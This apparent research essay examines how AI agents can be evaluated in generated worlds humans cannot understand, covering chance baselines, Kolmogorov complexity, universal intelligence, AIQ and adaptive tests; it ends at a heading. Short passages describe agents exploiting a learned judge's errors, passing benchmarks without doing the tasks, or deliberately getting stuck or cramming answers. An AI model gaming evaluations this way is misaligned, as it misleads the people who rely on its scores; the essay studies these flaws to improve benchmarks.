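# Evaluating AI in benchmark worlds that humans cannot understand

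## How success can be judged without understanding the world

A benchmark is a standard test that scores artificial intelligence (AI) systems on a set of tasks so that people can compare them. Most benchmarks depend on people to write the questions, work out the correct answers and grade the systems' replies against them. This is getting harder. Marro, Yu and colleagues recount in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) that mathematics benchmarks went from grade-school arithmetic to research problems that occupy experts for days within about five years. They define a "post-comprehension regime" as one in which people can no longer reliably do at least one of four things: write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers, judge whole solutions, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one.

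A test can also use a world that people have never understood. A program can generate a world whose rules nobody designed for people to understand, put an AI system in it and count how often the system reaches some goal. The count is easy to produce, but whether it means anything depends on which parts of the test people still understand and what they compare the count with.

### Agent, world and reward

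The standard vocabulary for such tests comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007) chose it in *Universal Intelligence* because it assumes very little about the system being tested, which is called the agent. The agent acts in a benchmark world, or environment, which consists of states and rules for moving between them. At each turn, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment and responds with an action. The reward is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads two tossed 50-cent coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

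The rules that generate the reward define the agent's goal, much as a trainer defines a dog's task by giving it treats, so nobody has to explain the goal in words. A full description of the world includes these rules, so it is also a full description of the test. The framework therefore suits worlds that contain no human concepts.

The success condition is the rule that decides whether a state or an answer counts as reaching the goal. The evaluator is whoever or whatever issues the score, and a checker is a program that applies the success condition mechanically. Ground truth is the correct answer, or the actual state of affairs, against which the evaluator judges a result. Reward and score are often the same number, but the agent uses the reward and people use the score. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, advises keeping the two separate when an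 AI model is the judge. An agent trained on a judge's rewards may have learned to exploit that judge's errors, in which case the same judge will overrate it.

### A world with 256 states

A benchmark world might have 256 states, numbered 0 to 255, and give the agent four buttons. Each button has a hidden table that gives the next state for every current state. The agent sees the state numbers only after a fixed secret shuffle, so state 12 might appear as 201 and state 13 as 58. The agent succeeds if it reaches state 173 within 100 steps.

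A person watching the agent play sees numbers in no apparent order and button presses with no obvious purpose. But success is still easy to check, because the program that runs the world holds the true state in memory. After each step, the program compares that state with the target, 173, and adds one to a counter if they match. The comparison takes a single line of code and would be just as accurate in a world with a billion states.

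A human can understand some of these four things without understanding the others: the world's rules, the goal, the agent's solution and the method of checking. In the 256-state world, a person doesn't understand the rules, and can read the solution's list of button presses without knowing why it works. But they do understand the goal and the method of checking, which is enough to trust the counter.

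Other tests leave different gaps in what people can understand or check. A chess player knows the rules and the goal but may still have no idea why a strong program's move is good. With machine-checked proofs, Marro and colleagues point out that a formal check only establishes that a solution meets its specification, which may be wrong. They add that people must operate a checking tool correctly, interpret its output and trust its implementation, so the checking itself can become hard to understand. With robots, the judge often can't see everything that matters. *Physical AI* gives the example of a learned judge that works from video and misses excessive force, or a helping hand outside the frame. In the 256-state world the checker reads the whole state, whereas the evaluator in a thought experiment about a guarded diamond has only instrument readings.

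### What a score has to beat

Suppose the agent presses buttons at random and every step lands on one of the 256 states with equal probability. Each step then misses state 173 with probability 255/256, and the probability of at least one hit in 100 steps is

$$1 - \left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{100} \approx 0.32.$$

This is the chance baseline, the score an agent would get by acting at random. An agent that scores 32% has shown no evidence of skill. Suppose another agent succeeds in 95 out of 100 runs, each from a random starting state. Chance would give about 32 successes, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 95 is about 13 standard deviations higher and luck is not a serious explanation. The agent's behaviour must exploit some regularity in the world, and the evaluator can conclude this without knowing what the regularity is.

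The baseline depends heavily on the step limit. Random play succeeds about 4% of the time if the limit is 10 steps instead of 100, and about 98% of the time if it is 1,000. A raw success rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless the step limit is reported with it.

Trivial strategies other than random play are also worth trying. If one of the four tables happens to lead most states to 173 within a few steps, an agent that always presses the corresponding button will score far above 32%. It exploits a real regularity that it did nothing to find. The problem is milder in the Two Coins Game, where uniformly random guesses are right a third of the time and always guessing "one head" is right half the time.

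Designers of serious benchmarks have missed this. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer-service agents. It scored 38%, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these is that nothing changes, so an agent that does nothing passes. The effect is much smaller on τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes only 5 of 115.

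The baseline can be measured in advance even for fairly rich worlds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small puzzle games, maps each level as a graph of states and moves to calculate or bound the probability that random play wins. The limit on this probability is 1 in 10,000, though opening levels, which serve as tutorials, may exceed it. For one of them, the probability is exactly 1 in 355.

### When nobody can write the counter

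If the world keeps its 256 states but the goal changes to "the inhabitants are well off", the checker has nothing to compare the true state with. The program still holds that state, but a number such as 173 doesn't show whether anyone in it is well off. Someone first has to decide which states count as the inhabitants being well off.

Suppose the state number describes eight inhabitants, with one binary digit for each: 1 for fed, 0 for hungry. State 173 is 10101101 in binary, so five inhabitants have food and three do not. If "well off" means that everyone has food, only state 255 counts, and the chance baseline remains 32%. If it means that most of them have food, 93 states count, including 173, and a random player is practically certain to reach one of them within 100 steps. Someone else may object that one good moment in 100 steps is not welfare and that the food has to last. Success can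 be counted without error under each of these readings, but the results can differ for the same run, and more computing power would not show which reading to use.

When no explicit rule over states defines a quality, one fallback is to use a judge. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with agents that act through physical bodies, such qualities may require human or learned judgment, and evaluators should audit the learned judges against human assessments. This works for judging whether a kitchen is tidy, but it requires people who can tell whether a state is good, and there may be no such people for a world that humans cannot understand.

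### Why checking can be easier than solving

The checker in the 256-state world reads the true state, while the agent sees shuffled numbers. Many tests don't need a checker with extra information, because confirming an answer takes less work than finding it. For example, finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

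The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors grows with the size of the number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports that an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude in September 2026 to help factor a 270-digit number, which took coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. An ordinary laptop can multiply the factors back together almost instantly. Factoring is hard by published methods, but some caution is warranted about assuming that no faster method exists, since Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A faster method would not change the evaluator's task, because multiplication confirms the factors without anyone having to understand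 how they were found.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, and others are not. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as an easy case, because a filled grid takes far less time to check than to complete. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. The essay adds that preparation can make a task easier to check than to do, even if it wasn't before, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes test cases.

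Checking an answer can even be harder than producing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes. But if they share only the product, no known method can confirm that it has exactly two prime factors much faster than factoring it would. The check becomes easy if they also provide the primes, so the difficulty of checking depends partly on what evidence the solver provides.

When an answer is too long to check in full, a particular mistake in it may still be easy to confirm. Marro and colleagues contrast certifying a 50-page proof with deciding whether one disputed step follows from the step before. They use "witness" to mean a small piece of evidence that proves a specific error, such as a counterexample or a failing test. A confirmed witness shows that the answer is wrong. If nobody finds one, the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong.

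Relying on easy checks limits what a test can measure. Smith's test, an early proposal in which a program generates problems and scores the replies, admits only problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, accepted this restriction as a practical matter but saw no reason to build it into a definition of intelligence. Their objection seems right, since a system might excel at the problems the test leaves out without scoring any higher.

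### Kolmogorov complexity

A world that looks like noise can have simple rules. Suppose the rule for one button is "add 7, and start again from 0 after 255". After the shuffle, a person will probably see no pattern in the observations, but the rule still fits in a few words. An irregular table has no pattern that would shorten it, so writing down its 256 entries of 8 bits each takes 2,048 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity makes this difference exact. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string of bits $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

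$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $l(p)$ is its length and $U$ is the reference machine, the computer that runs the program. Compare two strings of 18 bits:

010101010101010101

100111010110001011

The instruction "write 01 nine times" produces the top string, and "write 01 a billion times" is hardly longer, so a string like this stays simple however far it continues. The bottom string looks like coin tosses. If it continues that way, the shortest program that produces it will almost certainly have to contain the string more or less in full. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

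The choice of reference machine has a limited effect. Legg and Hutter explain that one general-purpose machine can simulate another with a fixed extra program, so switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits, the same for every string. That constant could be much larger than 18 bits, but it is usually negligible compared with a trillion bits.

A more serious limitation is that no program can compute $K$ for every string. A short program that prints a string proves that $K$ is at most the program's length, but such a program may exist even if nobody has found it. For example, the string 011011100101110111 looks as irregular as the coin tosses, but it is the numbers 0 to 7 written one after another in binary.

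Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely intricate world that is trivially easy because the reward is always at its maximum, whatever the agent does. Their measure of universal intelligence weights worlds by Kolmogorov complexity, so that simpler ones count for more.

### Recognition, validity and relevance

A working counter leaves several questions about a benchmark unanswered. Recognition is whether the evaluator's verdict of success matches actual success. Validity is whether the score measures the ability people think it measures, and relevance is whether that ability matters outside the test. A benchmark can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

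Recognition of success is perfect by construction in the 256-state world, but often imperfect in ordinary software. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the checker had rejected a result that satisfied the task. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken; one, for example, asked for the battery level of a machine that had no battery data. Checkers that read the machine's state directly, as the counter does, also made errors. Those of one benchmark, OSWorld, missed valid alternative solutions in 14% of its audited runs because the success condition listed too few acceptable outcomes.

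The audit covered only recorded failures, so it gives no rate for false successes, which also occur. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them.

Validity can fail even when every verdict is right. The do-nothing agent in τ-bench left the non-refundable tickets unchanged, as the task required, but its score did not measure knowledge of airline rules. Zhu and colleagues make the same distinction, calling recognition "outcome validity" and using "task validity" for the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested.

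For abstract abilities such as reasoning, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) borrows methods from psychological testing. One is to check whether a benchmark's scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and not with scores on unrelated tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this to 56 benchmarks. On one of them, a test of social bias, the ranking of models by accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. The method has some appeal for incomprehensible worlds, because people can compare rankings without understanding the questions. But they need a clear idea of what the ability is, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks in one review rested on a contested definition or on none.

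Hidden goals make validity even harder to establish. Legg and Hutter note that when rewards are the only instructions, a test confounds learning what the task is with being able to do it, as also happens in tests on animals. An agent that scores 32% in the 256-state world may be unable to work out the tables, or it may have worked them out but never discovered that 173 was the goal state. Rerunning the test with the goal disclosed would distinguish these cases.

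The usual complaint about the relevance of benchmarks is that their tasks resemble real work but are not real work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who point out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The 256-state world does not even resemble work. Nobody needs an agent that reaches state 173, so a score of 95% matters only if skill at finding hidden rules carries over to tasks where people have something at stake. The counter cannot show whether it does, so evaluators need to compare the scores with how the same agents perform elsewhere.

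## Random computable worlds: universal intelligence and its sampled tests

An agent's score in the 256-state world is weak evidence about how it would do in any other world. Legg and Hutter proposed scoring agents across every world that a computer could run. They informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and turned this definition into a formula that gives each agent a single number. Nobody can calculate this number exactly, but later researchers designed tests that approximate the idea with randomly generated worlds.

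### Deriving the measure

The formula needs a number for how well the agent does in one world. If that number is total reward, the ranking of two agents can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 on every turn. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns their totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they are 900 and 936.

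The usual remedy is to discount the future, for example by making each turn's reward worth 5% less than the one before. This gives an agent little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks need a longer view. Legg and Hutter instead admit only worlds whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so that each world's own rules settle how much early success counts against late success. The value of agent $\pi$ in world $\mu$ is then its expected total reward, where $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$:

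$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \leq 1$$

Legg and Hutter's set of worlds, $E$, contains every world that has this cap on rewards and whose probabilities a program can compute. Such a world may still involve chance, since a program can compute the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. The set excludes worlds that no finite program describes, which no computer could run as a test.

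The set contains infinitely many worlds, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. An agent in an unfamiliar world is in the same position, because many theories fit what it has seen so far. Since simple worlds get more weight, agents that favor simple theories will do better on average.

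The weight of a world is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the weighted sum of its values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

A world with a 3-bit program has a weight of $2^{-3} = 1/8$, or 0.125. A world with a 10-bit program has a weight of $2^{-10} = 1/1{,}024$, or about 0.001. An agent that earns half of the available reward in the 3-bit world adds 0.0625 to its score, while an agent that earns all of the reward in the 10-bit world adds less than 0.001. On most reference machines, a world's program would have to be longer than 3 bits, but the ratio between two weights depends only on the difference in length, so seven extra bits always make a world count 128 times less.

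Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it doesn't exploit any regularities in its world. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since it plays only chess and chess is one fairly complex world among many. A simple learning program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. But it fails in a world that rewards an action only if it differs from the previous one, which an agent with a longer memory can handle.

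Another of their worlds resembles a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward every turn. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down on the next turn gives a large one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent has to look two rewards ahead to see this. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable world, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

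### Why success cannot be misjudged

The checkers in ordinary software benchmarks made mistakes because their success conditions did not quite match what people wanted. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the world outputs a reward just as it outputs an observation, and success means receiving that reward. The reward does not stand for some further goal, so the definition settles what counts as success, however strange the world is.

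Legg and Hutter have the world itself issue the reward for convenience, and they concede that this is a simplification. Strictly, they write, reward is an interpretation of the world's state, and the physical universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. A more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that reads the state and issues the reward. One could then ask, as with any checker, whether that system had read the state correctly. The question hardly arises in a randomly generated world, because nobody had a purpose that the reward could misrepresent.

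### Dobrev's thousand worlds

*The IQ of Artificial Intelligence* (Dobrev, 2018) describes a finite exam of this kind with 1,000 worlds. Each world is a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A program fills in the machine's instructions with pseudorandom numbers, which look random but are the same whenever the generator starts from the same value, so all candidates face identical worlds. In each world, the candidate plays at most 1,000 games of up to 1,000 moves. A win scores 1, a draw 1/2 and a loss 0, and the candidate's IQ is its average score.

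The candidate has to work out the rules as it plays. The machine's tapes keep their contents between games, so one game can affect the next. Some of Dobrev's scoring rules prevent perverse strategies. A game that runs past 1,000 moves counts as a draw, and if another 1,000 moves bring no result, the candidate takes a loss. If the candidate reaches a position with no legal moves, all its remaining games in that world count as losses. Without this rule, a candidate that was doing badly could protect its average by getting stuck on purpose.

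In many generated worlds, the candidate wins every game or loses every game whatever it does. Dobrev discards these and expects that as few as two or three in 1,000 will be worth keeping. To find them, Dobrev runs a player that moves at random through each world once. Dobrev keeps the world if the player wins at least once, loses at least once, never gets stuck and receives no more than ten of the automatic draws and losses.

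This filter lets through some worlds where the moves don't affect the result. For example, a world might award a win in every odd-numbered game and a loss in every even-numbered one. The random player both wins and loses there, so the world passes, yet every candidate will score 1/2. If half of the 1,000 worlds were like this, a perfect candidate could score no more than 0.75, only slightly above the IQ of 0.7 that a program must exceed for Dobrev to class it as AI.

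Dobrev admits that 0.7 is arbitrary and would change it if it proved far from the human level. He also thinks the test does not suit people, which would make the human level hard to find. An untrained person would not notice the regularities unless they were presented visually or in another convenient form, though a trained person who took notes might learn to. People also bring prior experience, differ in how seriously they take the task and have no fixed thinking time. An experiment on small random worlds gives these doubts some support, since people did no better in it than a simple learning program.

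Since the 1,000 worlds are fixed, someone could write a program with the right moves for each of them built in. Dobrev calls such a program a "crammer" and would catch it by generating the next 1,000 worlds and testing it again. Legg and Hutter don't care whether an agent uses reasoning or a gigantic look-up table, as long as it succeeds across the full range of worlds. This position works for their definition but not for a sample of 1,000 worlds, because a table can cover only the worlds in the sample.

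The exam was only a specification. Dobrev suggested that a student could write the code, and had no candidate programs to test.

### AIQ: sampling worlds by tossing coins

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their method avoids calculating Kolmogorov complexity. If a computer writes a program by choosing each bit at random, a particular program of 3 bits will turn up once in 8 attempts on average, and one of 10 bits once in 1,024. Short programs already appear more often, in the right proportion, so the test can use a plain average:

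$$\text{AIQ}(\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled programs, and $R_i$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ collects in one trial of the world that program $i$ defines. The weighting differs slightly from the original because a world that several programs describe gets weight from all of them, not only from the shortest.

Legg and Veness wrote the worlds in BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions. On each turn, the test puts the agent's current and earlier actions on the program's input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the second becomes the observation. Legg and Veness also added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so some worlds involve chance.

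In BF, a comma reads a symbol and a full stop writes one. The program `,..` copies the latest action to both the reward and the observation, provided that action comes first on the input tape. With five symbols, 0 to 4, action 4 then earns +100 and action 0 earns −100. Any agent that tries each action a few times will find the best one. Longer programs have loops and memory and are much harder to follow. Legg and Veness inspected a variety of worlds and found many of those with 30-symbol programs "quite incomprehensible".

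They removed pointless code, such as an instruction to add 1 followed by one to subtract 1, and discarded programs that lacked a read instruction or a write instruction. They also discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps on a single turn. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit.

The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards. In practice, the test runs every program both ways, which brings the expected score of a random agent to exactly 0. In worlds where actions make no difference, the rewards from the two versions cancel on average for any agent, so the test does not need Dobrev's filter to exclude these worlds.

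Legg and Veness compared six agents. With 100,000 turns in each world and five symbols, they came out in the order that the researchers had expected:

| Rank | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the world and plans by simulating possible futures; a practical approximation of AIXI |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0) but also credits earlier steps that led to a reward |
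| 4 | Q(0) | Estimates the long-term reward of each action after each observation |
| 5 | Freq | Tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations |
| 6 | Random | Picks every action at random; AIQ of 0 |

The first five agents, which all learn, scored above 0. Every agent except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing power, faced 10,000 sampled programs. Scores fell when the agents had fewer turns to learn, and only MC-AIXI changed rank. Its elaborate model seems to take longer to learn but to give better results eventually. MC-AIXI scored consistently higher when it ran more simulations before each action. This is modest evidence that the test is valid, since a measure of general ability should rise when a planner plans more. Legg and Veness accept that no experiment could confirm that a test of intelligence is correct.

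Vadinský (2018) repeated the experiment in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. The results for Freq and the three Q agents closely matched the originals, but those for MC-AIXI did not. Changing the number of available actions also had some effect, which Legg and Veness had not found. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but sensitive to its settings, and suspected that its worlds were not complex enough.

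Later results are consistent with that suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, which use neural networks to choose actions. The methods differed greatly after short training, but after enough training their best scores were comparable to those of ordinary Q-learning. In worlds with only a handful of symbols, a neural network may have little advantage over Q-learning's table of estimates. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, have since applied the same test to another neural-network method.

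### Uncomputability and the pull of simple worlds

Nobody can compute universal intelligence, but Legg and Hutter defend it on the grounds that a definition serves a different purpose from a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity of any kind. No one can check for every regularity, so statisticians test for particular ones. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests.

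This seems a fair answer, and sampling makes it practical. An older test, the C-test, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program, whereas AIQ runs only the programs it draws. However, AIQ leaves out worlds that are slow to compute, so it estimates performance over a somewhat different set of worlds. Legg and Veness expect better hardware to narrow this gap, and they saw no measurable effect when they raised the computing limit.

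The dominance of simple worlds is a bigger problem. If the four buttons of the 256-state world have irregular tables, describing them takes about 8,192 bits, so the world's weight is around $10^{-2466}$. An agent could master this world and any number of similarly complex ones that people are likely to build without visibly changing its score. AIQ also favors simple worlds, but less strongly. Almost 40% of the programs that passed Legg and Veness's checks had ten symbols or fewer, though a substantial share had 20 or more.

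Dobrev defends the emphasis on simple worlds by arguing that agents get the same time in every world, so failing a simple one is a serious weakness, while success in a complex one may be a lucky guess. Legg and Hutter add that a very high score requires good performance in most simple worlds and reasonable performance in many complex ones. Both points help to justify low scores for agents that miss easy patterns. But the emphasis on simple worlds is less useful for comparing strong agents, which will all have mastered those worlds and will differ mainly in complex ones that have little effect on the score.

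Because the score gives more weight to shorter programs, a large part of it comes from the shortest ones, which define worlds that a person could understand by reading a few symbols of code. A researcher who wants to know how agents cope with worlds that humans cannot understand would need to report results for longer programs separately.

### The choice of reference machine

Changing the reference machine can add up to a fixed number of bits to a world's Kolmogorov complexity. Because the complexity is an exponent in the world's weight, a difference of 10 bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024, though the same difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string. Suppose world A takes 3 bits and world B takes 10 bits on one machine, and the lengths are reversed on another. An agent that succeeds only in A will beat an agent that succeeds only in B on the first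 machine and lose to it on the second.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how bad this can get. They use discounted rewards, scaled so that every score lies between 0 and 1. For an AIXI built with an ordinary reference machine, one can define a world in which its first action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever. This world is computable, so some reference machine gives it 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

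Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Their construction uses a world that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the favoured behaviour and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They conclude that the intelligence score, which Hutter had helped to devise, is entirely subjective.

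These machines seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the probabilities he needed do not exist. Another idea is to require that translating programs between a machine and some standard machine adds little to their length, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard.

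It may not exclude much, either. The machine that punishes departures from a favoured behaviour can run the ordinary machine's programs with only about 10 extra bits each, if the threat is to remain effective until an agent's expected reward falls to 0.001. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the favoured behaviour, which can be as short as "do nothing".

Legg and Veness accept that problematic reference machines exist but expected a simple, natural one to behave sensibly. BF, the first they tried, did. The agents' ranking also stayed the same when they changed the number of symbols and the order in which programs write rewards and observations. But these were all variants of one language, and Vadinský found more sensitivity than Legg and Veness had. Lisp, which is designed around lists, would favour worlds with a list structure, and a machine with three-dimensional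 space and elementary physics built in would favour worlds like the real one. The more recent C-test ONE uses a language model as its reference machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that bad machines exist, but not that switching between ordinary programming languages changes how ordinary agents compare. Testing this requires experiments with more than one language. Until someone compares agents across very different languages, an AIQ score is best read as a score for BF worlds.

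### Rewards that nobody chose

The reversal of rewards in AIQ shows how little the goals mean. AIQ runs each program once as it is and once with its rewards negated, so behaviour that scores well in one run scores badly in the other, and neither goal is better than its opposite. If a random program rewards the agent for writing a 4 after two 0s, the agent achieves only a higher score by doing so.

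Legg and Hutter can reply that the particular goals do not matter, because the score measures how quickly an agent discovers an arbitrary goal and learns to pursue it. An agent that works out what brings reward in thousands of unfamiliar worlds, and then obtains it, would be a powerful and flexible technology. Testing with goals that nobody chose has an advantage, because the agent cannot rely on knowing what people usually want.

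However, a low score does not establish a lack of ability. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, since reversing the rewards turns the best possible agent into the worst. An agent that reliably finds the lowest reward must learn as much about each world as one that finds the highest, yet the measure would rank it below an agent that acts at random. That ranking is reasonable if the benchmark's purpose is to pick a helpful system.

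Relevance depends on how far the skill transfers. Human goals are not a random sample of computable reward rules, and people pursue them with a great deal of prior knowledge, in a world of objects and other agents. Legg and Veness recognise this when they discuss complex reference machines, and suggest that the best one would closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up in the test as often as it does in reality. Such a machine would make the scores more relevant, but it would be far harder to build, and its designers would need to understand the world they were modelling.

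### Whether one number is enough

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to the idea of measuring intelligence on a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and agree that it is more general when it covers a broader range of them. But the number of possible goals and environments is vast, and they think any way of sorting them into types and weighing the types against each other is arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different figure.

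Legg and Hutter meant their formula to avoid this. A conventional intelligence test reflects its designers' opinions about, for example, how much weight to give logic relative to language, whereas program length comes from the theory of computation and is not specific to any culture or species. Legg and Hutter admitted that some of the problem remained in the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter's results strengthen Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case considerably, because each reference machine amounts to a different model in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense. Without a criterion for which machines are natural, preferring one to another requires an argument from outside the formula.

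Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable world and better in some. Such an agent would rank higher under any weighting, so comparing agents world by world can't give even a partial ranking that is independent of the weights. If two agents behave differently, there is some history after which they choose different actions. A computable world can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever for the weaker agent's choice and 0 forever for the other, so the weaker agent does better in that world.

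Any ranking of agents across all computable worlds therefore depends on the weights, though some weightings are more sensible than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that rival models will be about as plausible needs more support when the agents are as far apart as Random and MC-AIXI, because only a peculiar reference machine would rank Random first. But when agents have different strengths, the choice of weights could easily decide their order, and an average hides those strengths. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest, and someone still has to choose these when the worlds are randomly generated.

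## People and a simple learning program in the same random worlds

AIQ compared programs only with other programs, but a universal scale should also cover people, animals and future machines. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) designed a test for all of them in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They and other researchers built a small prototype and gave it to 20 people and to Q-learning, a simple learning program, and the people did no better than the program.

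### Making a universal test usable

Rewards again replace instructions, since an animal or a young child could not follow an explanation of the task. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe a chimpanzee that sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching one of three buttons. Negative rewards need not mean punishment. An ape might get no fruit for a low reward, one piece for a middling one and two for a high one.

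Legg and Hutter's formula needed several changes before anyone could use it this way. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so simplest worlds would carry about 95% of its weight. They also admit only "reward-sensitive" worlds, where at every point at least two courses of action lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. This excludes worlds where actions make no difference, which Dobrev's filter only partly does. An agent can still make irreversible mistakes, as long as its later choices still affect its rewards. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. It could pass if a loss after 45 moves scored better than a loss after 25.

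The worlds must also be balanced, with rewards between −1 and 1, so that random behaviour earns 0 on average, as in AIQ. The score is the average reward per step, so an agent can't raise it just by acting faster. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with the length of a world's program plus the logarithm of its longest response time.

Difficulty adapts to the test-taker. The test starts with the simplest worlds and a time limit of about a microsecond. If the agent earns an average reward of $r$ in a world of complexity $\xi$, the next world has complexity

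$$\xi_{\text{new}} = \xi\left(1 + \frac{r}{2}\right).$$

A reward of 0.6 at complexity 10 leads to a world of complexity 13, and a reward of −0.2 leads to one of complexity 9. The time limit grows by half after every world, whatever the result. It passes one second after 35 worlds, which take about three seconds in total, so a person would get zero reward in many worlds before having time to act. The examiner can stop the test at any time, and the score is the average reward over all the worlds up to that point. A longer test gives a more reliable score and makes the agent's speed less important.

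The difficulty adjustment depends on the size of each win or loss, which is meant to prevent cheating. If a narrow loss lowered the difficulty as much as a big win raised it, an agent could score nearly 1 in an easy world, narrowly lose the next and return to easy worlds indefinitely. Under the formula, an agent must lose about as much as it gained to bring the difficulty back down.

Under this rule, if the complexity settles at a level that suits the agent, its gains and losses must nearly cancel, so strong and weak agents could both average close to 0. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the complexity to keep rising, because complex worlds contain simple patterns that a capable agent can exploit. They leave open whether the score converges to something other than 0. If it doesn't, the better measure would be the complexity level that an agent reaches, which they treat only as extra information.

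### Good and Evil

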